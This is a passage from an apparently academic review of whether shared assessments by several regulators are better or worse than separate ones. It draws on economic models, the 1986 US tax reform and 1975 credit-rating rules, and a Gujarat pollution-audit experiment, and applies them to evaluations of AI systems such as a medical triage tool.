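To make up for the loss of separate evaluations, a shared evaluation would have to cut its miss rate in the example from 40% to 23.2%, or to 6.4% if the separate evaluators really were independent. Extra money might achieve this if it pays for different methods. Running more cases of the same kind won't reveal a fault that this kind of case doesn't trigger. For instance, the language models that marked down frequent emergency visitors would have looked sound on any number of neutral patient records.

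### Pooling budgets, and relying on others to pay

Whether a shared evaluation gets that extra money depends on how its users divide the cost. Suppose each of n regulators values an evaluation of quality q at b·ln(q), where b measures how much the regulator cares. One more unit of quality is then worth b/q, which falls as q rises. Quality costs c per unit.

A regulator acting alone buys quality q until the value of the next unit, b/q, falls to its cost, c, so it buys q = b/c. If n regulators fund one evaluation jointly, the next unit is worth nb/q to them together, so they buy nb/c. If each regulator instead decides separately how much to contribute, it compares the cost with only its own benefit. Contributions then stop once total quality reaches b/c, the amount one regulator would have bought alone.

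With b = 60, c = 10 and three regulators:

| Arrangement | Quality of each evaluation | Number of evaluations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluations | 6 | 3 | 180 |
| Shared, with agreed funding | 18 | 1 | 180 |
| Shared, with voluntary contributions | 6 | 1 | 60 |

If three regulators agree to fund a shared evaluation, they can get one three times as good for the total they would have spent separately. If they contribute voluntarily, they save two-thirds of that total, and each gets a report as good as the one it would have bought alone. In this model, then, free riding prevents the report from getting better but doesn't make it worse. It also leaves the regulators with one evaluation instead of three.

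If some regulators care more than others, the one that cares most pays for everything. With values of b of 60, 40 and 20, the first regulator buys six units. A seventh would cost €10 but be worth less than €7 to the second regulator, so the second contributes nothing, and neither does the third. Joint funding would have bought 12 units. This is another way the strictest regime can set the standard, but it gives the other regulators little reason to employ people who could judge the result.

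In practice the developer often pays for the test, which creates other problems. Regulators still spend staff time reading the file, asking follow-up questions and requesting missing results, and the same calculation applies to that time.

Pooling may also improve the assessors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns and spread good practice, and shared assessment makes companies easier to compare. This supports having one auditor see many companies, not having many regulators read one report. But the two are connected, because regulators who pool their budgets can fund a specialist team that none of them could afford alone.

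### Several overseers and one developer

Regulators usually have to check a company that knows more about its product than they do and may prefer to hide a fault. The pooling model leaves this out because it assumes regulators can simply buy quality. Economists call the checkers "principals" and the party they check the "agent", and several have studied agents with more than one principal.

In Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), two legislative committees oversee one government agency. Either can pay for an audit, which has probability π of revealing the agency's true efficiency. Whatever one committee learns also reaches the other, as it would through a shared file. Both committees want the agency's project to go well, so a failure of oversight can't come from a conflict between them.

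They may still audit too little. The first audit succeeds with probability π. A second audit helps only if the first fails, so it adds π(1 − π) to the probability of success.

Suppose the truth is worth 100 to each of two committees, an audit costs 22, and each audit succeeds 60% of the time. A second audit is then worth 24 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit, and at least one audit succeeds 84% of the time. If a better method raises each audit's success rate to 70%, a second audit is worth only 21. One committee then leaves the auditing to the other, and the chance that they learn the truth falls to 70%. Gailmard proves that a better method can also make oversight worse in the full model, though it need not.

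For AI, this means a better shared evaluation could persuade other regulators to stop checking, and the loss of their scrutiny could outweigh the improvement. But Gailmard also allows for private benefits from auditing, such as good publicity for a politician who exposes waste. Similarly, a regulator that gets public credit for finding a fault has more reason to read a file that others have already approved.

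*Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) considers two financiers who back the same entrepreneur and can't see the profit. If they monitor with efforts p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, they can verify a share p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ of it. When one financier's effort is 0.6, extra effort by the other achieves only 40% of what it would if the first did no monitoring. If the two choose their efforts separately, each leaves work to the other, and they may monitor less than a single merged financier would.

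If the financiers can coordinate their monitoring, or verify each other's, they monitor more than the merged financier. This half of the result probably doesn't carry over to AI, because it arises from the financiers competing for the same profit. One of them asks for a smaller payment and monitors more to persuade the other that profits are low, so that the other asks for less. Regulators don't normally divide up a developer's income, but they may well be unable to see how thoroughly other regulators have looked. For example, a note that another authority has reviewed the triage file doesn't show how long its staff spent on it.

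Not every model predicts free riding. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, find that two regulators who don't coordinate monitor a firm more than two who do. The firm in their model can inflate its costs and pocket the difference. Monitoring discourages this and makes it cheaper for the firm to work efficiently, which each regulator counts as an extra benefit to itself. Caro Burnett and Carrasco say their result differs from that of Khalil and colleagues partly because of this effect and partly because they assume the regulators' efforts are complements, meaning that one regulator's work makes the other's more productive. More monitoring isn't a pure gain, because the regulators also accept higher costs and the firm puts less effort into reducing them.

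One version of this model resembles a shared AI assessment whose readers decide separately. The regulators coordinate their monitoring, as they might through a common outside auditor, but each sets its own payments to the firm. In the main example, the firm keeps more than it would under a single regulator. If the regulators also monitor separately, it keeps less. Coordinating both monitoring and payments works best. The example is a mild warning against assuming that shared evidence with separate judgements is always a safe compromise. It is only mild because AI regulators don't pay developers to meet cost targets.

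Researchers could find out whether regulators' efforts are complements for a particular file. If a device regulator and an equality authority both recalculate the triage tool's calibration, the second calculation adds little. But if the device regulator obtains patient records that the equality authority can use to test for invariance, the device regulator's work makes the equality authority's work more valuable, and free riding is less likely.

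### Where the testers spend their time

A company may be able to afford another test but have nobody qualified to run it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when people divide limited effort between work that can be measured and work that can't. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

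They also ask how strongly an employer should reward the measurable work. If measurement is exact, the best reward for each unit of it is

B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the employee gives up half a unit, the best reward is 6. If the two kinds of work support each other, so that each unit of measured work brings half a unit more of the other, s is −0.5 and the best reward is 14. When measurement is inexact and the employee dislikes risk, the best reward has the same numerator but is smaller.

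In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus for the work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and every hour spent on one is an hour taken from the other, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. The homeowner does better with a fixed fee, provided the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

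Sharing an assessment can have the same effect as such a bonus. When the triage company writes separate files, a day's work on any question earns credit with one regulator. In a shared file, a day on a common question earns credit with three, while a day on a question that only one regime asks still earns credit with one. If the company has 100 days for testing and cares only about this credit, it will move days to the common questions until more work on them earns no more credit. The common questions may then get better answers, but the others will get worse ones, even if every regulator is as attentive as before.

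The result reverses if work done for one test makes another easier. Collecting suitable patient records and building software to run them through the tool takes a lot of work. Once the company has done this for a common accuracy test, changing each patient's sex and rerunning the cases takes little extra work. Sharing a file might then lead to more invariance tests, even if only one regulator wants them.

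Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For AI assessments, this supports a common core with annexes, in which the company does the shared tests once and answers each regime's own questions separately. By this reasoning, though, different people should write the core and the annexes, because staff working on both to one deadline could still neglect the annexes.

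### When a pass is valuable whatever it reveals

The argument so far assumes that regulators want the information in the file. But a company may want the verdict because rules attach benefits to it. In finance, a rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and some regulated investors get easier treatment if they hold highly rated securities. American regulators have written such benefits into several rules, including a 1975 rule on how much capital brokers must hold.

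*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, models an agency whose ratings inform investors and determine how regulators treat the rated securities. In the model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the number of high ratings, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information, because it earns more by inflating ratings so that investors can get around the rules.

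A simple version shows how sharing could have this effect on AI assessments. An assessor receives 100 products, half of them safe. Testing costs 5 per product and is always accurate. Buyers will pay 20 more for a product with a pass they can trust, and each regime that accepts the pass adds another 4 to its value. The assessor can charge the full value of every pass and nothing for a fail.

| Regimes that accept the pass | Profit from honest testing | Profit from passing everything untested |
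|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 400 |
| 2 | 900 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

With one or two regimes, the assessor earns most by testing honestly, but adding a third makes it more profitable to pass everything. Buyers aren't deceived, since they know a pass now gives them no information, but companies still pay 12 for it because three regimes accept it. Each regulator could think its own acceptance harmless, and none would have lowered its formal requirements.

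This depends on the regimes accepting the assessor's verdict. If they receive test results and decide for themselves, the assessor cannot sell a pass, although it can still make the results look good. The calculation also leaves out supervision. An EU notified body that passed everything would risk losing its designation and, with it, all its future income. That risk deters it only if somebody checks its decisions, and regulators who share its reports may each leave the checking to the others.

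### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and some produce the same observable effects. They differ in what else should change when regimes start sharing assessments, and in the conditions under which the change in quality should disappear.

| Mechanism | What to expect after sharing begins | When the effect should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive readers | Questions that only one regime asks go unanswered; answers to common questions stay the same | Each regime checks the file against its own list |
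| Limited testing time | Questions that only one regime asks get less work; common questions get more | Separate staff handle each regime's questions, or one test makes another cheaper |
| Lost second look | No single report gets worse, but more faults survive all the checks | The separate evaluators would have missed the same faults anyway |
| Free riding | Total effort by regulators stays flat or falls as more of them join | Regulators agree on contributions, or get credit for the faults they find |
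| Valuable verdict | More products pass; if the verdict is valuable enough, a pass says less about later safety | Regulators receive results without a verdict |
| Agreed pooling | Spending on the shared evaluation rises with each regulator that joins, and it finds more faults | The extra money buys only more of the same test |

Inattentive regulators and limited testing time would both leave gaps in the answers to questions that only one regime includes, so counting missing items can't show which is the cause. Answers to the shared questions can help separate the two. If those answers improve while the others get worse, testers have probably moved their time to the shared questions. If they stay the same and total spending falls, the company has probably learned that nobody notices the gaps. The remedies also differ, because closer reading by regulators doesn't create more qualified testers.

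When regulators share one evaluation, they lose the chance that a second one would catch what the first missed. Researchers cannot detect this loss by grading reports one at a time, because each report can be as good as before. They need someone independent to re-examine the AI system, preferably by a different method. If a second team using the original method finds little new but a team using another method finds a lot, the original evaluators shared a blind spot, and hiring more of them would not have helped.

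Pass rates are the hardest to interpret, because a rise after several regimes accept the same verdict could mean either that assessors have become lenient or that a better test led companies to fix their products before submitting them. More products would fail after sale if assessors had become lenient, and fewer if the test had improved.

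## Natural experiments in finance: one figure put to a second official use

When a new rule affects some companies but not others, for reasons the companies didn't control, researchers can compare the two groups before and after the change. They call this a natural experiment.

Two changes in American finance resemble a shared assessment, because officials took a figure that investors already relied on and put it to a second use. From 1987, Congress tied some companies' taxes more closely to the profits they report to investors. From 1975, regulators set capital requirements using the grades that selected agencies give to bonds. Investors kept using both figures, so researchers could check whether the figures had become less useful to investors.

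### One profit for investors and the tax office

American companies calculate their profit twice. Book income, the figure in their published accounts, is meant to show investors and lenders how the business is doing. Taxable income follows rules that Congress writes to raise money and encourage things like investment. The two figures can differ widely. Amazon reported a profit of $5.6 billion in 2017 and paid no federal income tax, as Richmond (2024) notes in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*.

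Some economists and politicians want to narrow the gap between book income, which companies report to shareholders, and taxable income, either by having companies report one profit figure to everybody or by taxing book income. They argue that companies would then report more honestly, because exaggerating profits to impress shareholders would increase their tax, and understating profits to save tax would disappoint shareholders.

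Hanlon (2021), in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms*, expects worse figures instead. Managers would report less than the company earned, tell shareholders that they had done it to save tax, and offer them some other, less regulated figure. Hanlon also expects that Congress would start rewriting accounting rules to suit its own needs. In 2020 it let some banks postpone a new standard for estimating bad loans, even though no tax revenue depended on it. (Hanlon concedes that accountants who study the question may be protecting their own turf.)

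The Tax Reform Act of 1986 let researchers test these predictions, because it linked the two profits more closely in two separate ways.

### The tax on book income

The Act contained a minimum tax for companies with many deductions. For 1987 to 1989, Congress based part of it on book income. Let B be book income, T taxable income and P certain deductions that the minimum tax did not allow. A company paid its ordinary tax or the following amount, whichever was larger:

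20% × [T + P + ½ × (B − T − P)]

The term with the ½ counted only if it was positive. Suppose a company had book income of $100 million, taxable income of $20 million and $10 million of such deductions. Its ordinary tax, at the 1987 rate of 40%, was $8 million. The minimum tax was 20% of $65 million, or $13 million, so it paid $13 million. If it had reported book income of $90 million, it would have paid $12 million. Each dollar it kept out of its published profit reduced its tax by 10 cents.

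In 1989 a senior Treasury official warned Congress that the rule "may be having a detrimental effect on the quality of financial reporting". Five early studies seemed to support this. According to Hanlon's review, all of them found that companies likely to owe the tax reported lower profits than other companies while it was in force. Dharmapala (2020) used the results of one, by Dhaliwal and Wang, to estimate that the affected companies' reported income fell by 17% between 1986 and 1987. That is a large response, since the tax reduced what a company kept from an extra dollar of book income by about 10%.

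Choi, Gramlich and Thomas argued that the five studies' results depended on how researchers had adjusted for company size, identified the companies likely to owe the tax and estimated the part of profit that managers can influence. They concluded that nobody yet knew whether companies had lowered their profits. Hanlon and Shevlin (2005), in *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income*, therefore called the evidence mixed. Hanlon's later review was more favourable to the five studies, because their main result survived Choi and colleagues' corrections, although it was more fragile than it had first seemed.

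Richmond's re-test poses a more serious challenge to the earlier findings. Researchers can't directly observe which companies faced the tax, so they usually look for companies that had been paying little tax relative to their reported profit. But some companies pay unusually little in a given year by chance, and their tax then returns to normal. As it does, the gap between their book income and taxable income shrinks, even if the law hasn't changed. A researcher who picks companies with low taxes in 1986 will therefore see the gap shrink in 1987 and may mistake this for tax avoidance.

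Richmond followed 845 companies from 1981 to 1992 and compared those that had paid less than 23% of book income in tax over 1984–1986 with the rest. Richmond then repeated the comparison with companies picked in earlier years, when there was no tax on book income to avoid, and the gap between the two groups shrank in much the same way. After subtracting this ordinary shrinkage, Richmond found almost no response to the tax. On the scale of Dharmapala's 17% fall, the new estimate is a rise of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.6% to a rise of 6.3%. Without the correction, Richmond's estimate was a fall of 16.5%, so the correction probably explains most of the disagreement.

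The 17% is therefore an unreliable measure of what a second use does to a figure. Richmond's explanation is that companies had stronger reasons to report high profits than to save 10 cents on the dollar. Hanlon describes an extreme case from earlier work with Erickson and Maydew, in which companies that committed accounting fraud paid an average of 11 cents in tax on every dollar of profit they had invented. Richmond found signs of a larger response at companies with weaker reasons to look profitable, such as those that paid their managers mostly in cash. The estimate for these companies corresponds to a fall of about 8%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no response.

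The minimum tax that Congress passed in 2022 may provide a new test. It takes 15% of large corporations' adjusted book income (Gravelle, *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, 2023), and Bloomberg Law's *Lowering Profits Seen as Tactic to Ease New US 15% Corporate Tax* (2024) reported that companies could reduce it by reporting lower profits. So far, few companies have had a reason to do so. Belnap and Hoopes write in Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026) that 401 public companies mentioned the tax in their 2024 filings but only 15 reported paying it. Their article covers tax planning and revenue, and doesn't test whether published profits became less accurate.

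### The forced switch to accrual accounting

The Act's other link affected far fewer companies, but the evidence on it is better. If a consulting firm finishes a job in December and the client pays in February, the firm records the income in December under accrual accounting and in February under the cash method. Before 1986, some public companies used accrual accounting in their published accounts and the cash method for tax. The Act made those with sales above $5 million use accrual accounting for tax as well.

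Managers have some discretion over when to record income. Before the change, a company that recorded a doubtful sale in December didn't have to pay tax on it until the money arrived. Afterwards, recording the sale in December could make the tax due earlier, so companies had a reason to record income later and expenses earlier.

Guenther, Maydew and Nutter (1997) found that they did. *Book-tax Conformity and Capital Structure* (Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin, 2016) describes the three ratios used in the 1997 study: money owed by customers to money owed to suppliers, sales to expenses, and cash received to cash paid out. When a company postpones recording its sales, the ratios that depend on accounting choices fall. At the companies that had to switch, the first two ratios fell significantly after the change. The studies of this switch are also less exposed to the problem that Richmond found,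 because researchers identified the affected companies by accounting method rather than by an unusually low tax bill.

Lower reported profits are not necessarily worse ones. If the companies had been exaggerating before, the tax might have made them more accurate, as supporters of a single figure predict. Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, tested this with share prices. They reasoned that investors react less to a profit figure if it contains more noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with how the business is doing. A simple version of the idea is

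price reaction = k × S / (S + N),

where k is the reaction to a perfectly accurate figure, S is the variance that comes from real performance and N is the variance that comes from noise. If N grows from a quarter of S to the same size as S, the reaction falls from 0.8k to 0.5k. A more accurate figure would produce a stronger reaction.

Hanlon and colleagues found that the link between profits and share returns weakened at the companies that had to switch, compared with companies that did not. So the tax seems to have done more than remove exaggeration. Managers had apparently been using their discretion partly to tell investors what they knew, and the tax made this more expensive.

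The study measures usefulness to investors, which is only one kind of quality, and it covers a small and unusual group of companies. The same Act also changed tax rates and many deductions. The comparison companies control for changes that affected all companies equally, but not for any that affected the switching companies more.

Blaylock and colleagues used the same change to compare the effects on lenders and shareholders. A lender mainly needs to know whether the company can repay, while a shareholder's return depends on how much profit is left over, so a less informative profit figure should hurt shareholders more. The results fit this. Compared with similar companies, the cost of raising money from shareholders rose by 1.1% for companies that had to switch, while their cost of borrowing did not rise significantly. They also came to rely more on debt. The same decline in a shared figure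 can harm one audience and hardly affect another, and asking only lenders about the quality of the accounts would have missed the decline.

Comparisons between countries support part of this. Hanlon's review describes work by Ali and Hwang, and by Atwood, Drake and Myers, which found profits less informative where tax rules and accounts were more closely linked. Studies of whether managers manipulate profits more in such countries disagree:

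- Joos and Lang concluded that close links in Europe had encouraged companies to report lower profits.
- Leuz and colleagues found no significant relation.
- Burgstahler and colleagues found more manipulation at private companies but not at public ones.
- An earlier study by Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin found more manipulation, and it was upwards.

Countries that closely link their tax and accounting rules also tend to differ from other countries in who writes accounting standards and how much companies depend on banks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the tax link. The American experiment deserves more weight because it compares companies within one country.

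Merging two figures can lose information even if nobody manipulates either of them. Using 20 years of American data, Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin (2005) found in *Evidence for the Possible Information Loss of Conforming Book Income* that book income and estimated taxable income each explained some movement in share returns that the other did not. The two figures had not actually been merged, but the researchers estimated from existing data that book income would have lost about half its explanatory power if companies had calculated it by the tax rules. This suggests that two calculations made for different purposes can check each other, and that merging them would remove that check.

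### Bond grades in capital rules

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Moody's, a large rating agency, grades bonds from Aaa, the safest, down to C. Bonds graded Baa or better are "investment grade", and those graded Ba or lower are "speculative".

Regulators had used ratings since the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying speculative bonds. In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. It counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, which at first meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other regulators then adopted the same list for their own rules.

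*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, describes how officials argued about whether to endorse agencies that are paid by the companies they rate. Some preferred to use market prices. The history also describes how scholars disagree about how much the decision mattered. Sylla treats it as a minor detail, while Partnoy argues that it turned the industry into a cartel that could keep selling its ratings even if they lost their value.

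Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, tested whether a given grade still indicated the same risk of default afterwards. If it did, bonds rated Baa in 1974 should default about as often as bonds rated Baa in 1976. They compared all American corporate bonds that had a Moody's rating at the end of May 1975 with those that Moody's first rated between July 1975 and December 1978. They counted defaults in both groups up to the end of 1987, so that both went through the same recessions. The later bonds had less time to default, which should have made them look safer.

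They defaulted more often. About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted, and the figure for the later ones was 4.3 percentage points higher. The gap shrank somewhat when Behr and colleagues compared only bonds with the same grade, but it remained significant. They then varied the dates and the bonds:

| What Behr and colleagues compared | Later group's extra defaults |
|---|---|
| Both groups over ten years, instead of up to 1987 | 5.3 to 5.8 percentage points |
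| Only ratings given or changed in the 42 months before the rule, against those in the 42 months after it | 2.8 percentage points |
| The main groups, leaving out ratings from the recession period of January 1974 to May 1975 | 4.7 percentage points |
| A false rule change in September 1973 | None; the estimate is slightly negative |
| A false rule change in April 1977 | Positive but not statistically significant |
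| Before and after S&P began charging borrowers in 1974 | None; the estimate is close to zero |

The false dates, or placebo tests, check whether ratings were declining steadily for reasons unrelated to the rule. If they were, the decline should also have shown up around 1973 and 1977. The last row tests whether Moody's instead relaxed its grades to compete after S&P switched from charging investors to charging borrowers, a year before the new rule. If so, the decline should have begun in 1974.

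In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, Behr and colleagues also report that companies Moody's first rated Baa after the change were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than those first rated Baa before it. This probably means 19 percentage points, since the 2014 draft gets its 19.5% from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. If 10 in 100 Baa companies had fallen before the change, about 29 would have fallen after it, rather than the 12 implied by a 19% relative increase. The increase across all investment grades was only 8%. Inflation should be worst at Baa, because borrowers just above speculative grade gain most from a generous rating.

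The grades still ranked bonds in the right order. After 1975, companies rated Baa were 3.6 times as likely to default as companies rated A, compared with 3.0 times before. Investors could still use the ratings to pick the safer of two bonds. Regulators were worse off because their rules relied on a grade meaning the same amount of risk over time, and the risk at a given grade had grown.

Rating inflation also varied with company size. Defaults rose more among small companies than among large ones, perhaps because the failure of a little-known borrower does less harm to an agency's reputation. The results for downgrades weakly suggested the opposite, that inflation was greater for large companies.

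### Separating official use from market power

The tests are good evidence that Moody's grades became more generous around June 1975, but weaker evidence of why. The SEC gave every agency on its list that status at once, and Behr and colleagues studied only Moody's, so there is no unaffected agency to compare it with. The main test also compares old bonds with new ones. When the researchers limited the earlier group to recent ratings, the gap fell to 2.8 points, so part of the original difference may have come from the mix of bonds.

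A bigger difficulty is that the SEC gave ratings an official use and made it hard for new agencies to compete at the same time. It added no other agency to its list until 1982. Behr and colleagues attribute the decline to both changes together and do not try to separate them. The barriers alone might have caused the decline, though other research has found that competition between agencies can either improve ratings or make them worse.

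Kisgen and Strahan found that after the rating agency DBRS gained official status in 2003, its ratings had more effect on companies' borrowing costs. Official status therefore makes a good rating worth more to a borrower. But Bruno and colleagues found no decline in the quality of ratings from Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, after it gained the same status.

Official use alone is evidently not enough to ruin a rating. Behr and colleagues think Egan-Jones kept its standards because investors, rather than borrowers, paid it. Investors want to know about bad bonds and can stop paying an agency that hides them, while borrowers want high grades. Moody's had charged borrowers since 1970, and those borrowers now needed its grades to satisfy regulators. Egan-Jones also joined a list that already included large agencies, and it gained no protection from rivals comparable to Moody's.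 With only one such agency, we can't tell which of these two differences mattered.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. In principle, this tests the effect of official use in reverse. If official use had inflated ratings, removing it should make them stricter, and if barriers to entry were to blame, removing it should change little, since the three large rating agencies still have about 85% of the market. But that same year Congress also required the SEC to set up an office to supervise the rating agencies. Stricter ratings after 2010 could come from the supervision, the removal of official uses or embarrassment over the crisis, so a simple comparison of ratings before and after the Act can't show whether official use had inflated them.

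### What carries over to AI

Where quality fell, the second use gave someone a new reason to change the figure. Companies that had to switch to accrual accounting could postpone tax by recording less profit. After 1975, borrowers needed high ratings for regulatory purposes and paid the agencies that awarded them. Simply giving another authority a copy of the accounts or the ratings would not have created either incentive.

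The same distinction applies to the triage tool. Suppose its maker finds that it misses 5.4% of emergencies and reports this to the device regulator. Also sending the report to a research institute gives the company no new reason to alter the figure. But suppose a health insurer starts to pay hospitals more for using tools that miss less than 5% of emergencies. The company could drop some ambiguous cases from its test set and report 4.9%. The device regulator would then receive the flattering figure too, even though its own rules had not changed. Investors were in the same position in 1975 and 1986, since the new rules were not about them.

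Most regimes that might share an AI assessment are more than readers in this sense, because a good result brings permission to sell, lighter duties or a better reputation. But the developer usually wanted a good result already for the first regime, so the effect depends on how much the extra reward adds. Richmond's findings suggest that a small addition may have no visible effect. Credit ratings are the closer parallel, because borrowers already wanted high grades and the 1975 rules made them want those grades more. In the similar case modelled by Opp, Opp and Harris, a large enough regulatory advantage makes it profitable to inflate ratings. AI developers also usually pay for their own evaluations, so their assessors resemble Moody's more than Egan-Jones.

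The tax case fits a different kind of sharing, in which the two uses favor opposite results. A laboratory may want to tell customers that its model is excellent at finding security flaws and tell a regulator that it is little help to hackers. If both claims have to rest on the same test, the laboratory can't exaggerate one without weakening the other. The argument for taxing book income relies on the same constraint, which could work for AI. The accrual studies suggest a worse outcome, in which the laboratory tests less thoroughly or publishes a vaguer result and then gives customers a separate demonstration that no regulator sees.

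There are good reasons not to assume that the effects would be the same size for AI evaluations. Investors mostly had to accept the published profit or grade, whereas an AI regulator can ask for individual test cases or have the company rerun the test. A file for several regulators also contains many results, and inflating one need not affect the others. Neither change in finance involved pooling money for better work. Companies still calculated two profits, and no regulator paid Moody's to study bonds more carefully. These experiments could therefore show harm from a second use, but were unlikely to show the benefits of a well-funded shared evaluation.

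Researchers could look for the same kind of harm in AI once enough results are public. They would need results from before and after a second regime attached a benefit to a particular score. If developers had begun to adjust their tests, scores should start to cluster just on the passing side of the threshold, and tools that barely passed should do worse in use than tools with the same score did before the change. The Baa companies followed this pattern, and downgrades rose most in the grade just above the threshold.

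## Controlled experiments on who pays and who checks the auditor

The evidence on credit ratings does not settle how much it matters who pays the assessor. Economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this more directly by changing who paid the auditors, and who checked them, at a random half of the factories in their sample.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

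Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and fills in a standard form. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. No audit firm may serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the board can decertify auditors for false reports.

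*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that in practice nobody trusted the system. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

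The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have these audits, most of them textile plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
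- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 35,000 or 40,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

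Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had also set most of their readings just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
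| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| All pollutants: average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some of the original gap may have arisen because auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could clean up for the day. But that doesn't easily explain why so many readings landed just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

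About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories, though capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves that estimate. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the board was likely to act on more honest reports about them. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

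Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but no randomly chosen group received accuracy pay alone. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could pocket a higher fee and carry on as before if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still win them customers if they weren't randomly assigned.

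The factories in both groups had to report the same pollutants on the same form to the same board, so audit quality can change greatly even when what is audited and who receives the report stay the same. If shared AI assessments turn out worse than separate ones, the reason may be that developers chose and paid the assessors. Conversely, if three regulators set up a joint scheme that pays evaluators from a central fund and repeats some of their tests, quality may rise because of the payment and the checks, but people could wrongly attribute the improvement to sharing. The Gujarat experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing because it didn't vary how many authorities used the reports.

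The colleges' repeat measurements were also limited because they used the same methods as the auditors. They could catch an invented reading, but not a pollutant that the standard method misses. This limit matters more for AI than for smoke. A second team that reran the triage company's accuracy test would likewise expose a false figure. But if neither team's cases mentioned earlier visits, the second team would not discover that the tool gives frequent emergency visitors too low a priority.

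India has since adopted part of the reform nationally. In August 2025 its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that assign environmental auditors to projects at random but leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence will also require pooled payment and real sanctions. The rules also let one registered auditor work under separate rules on eco-labels, electronic waste, plastics and batteries, and the ministry expects audit results to feed into a scheme of tradeable "green credits". Since random assignment and this wider sharing of auditors and results are arriving together, a simple before-and-after comparison won't separate their effects.

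### One message, two readers

Some laboratory experiments address sharing more directly because they vary how many people receive the same message. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play a game in which a sender sees whether a hidden state is heads or tails. The sender then tells a reader which it is, truthfully or not, and the reader chooses an action. Readers earn money by matching their action to the true state. The sender earns more from a well-informed reader in some versions and from a misinformed one in others. The students played first with one reader and then with two, who both received the same message.

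In theory, the sender should add up what the truth is worth with each reader and be honest if the total is positive for both heads and tails. The table gives those values in points (25 points were worth $1).

| Value of the truth to the sender: first reader, second reader | Truthful to first reader alone | Truthful to both |
|---|---|---|
| +10, +25 | 97% | 100% |
| +10, −15 | 97% | 80% |
| −15, +25 | 72% | 92% |
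| −15, −20 | 72% | 56% (not a significant change) |
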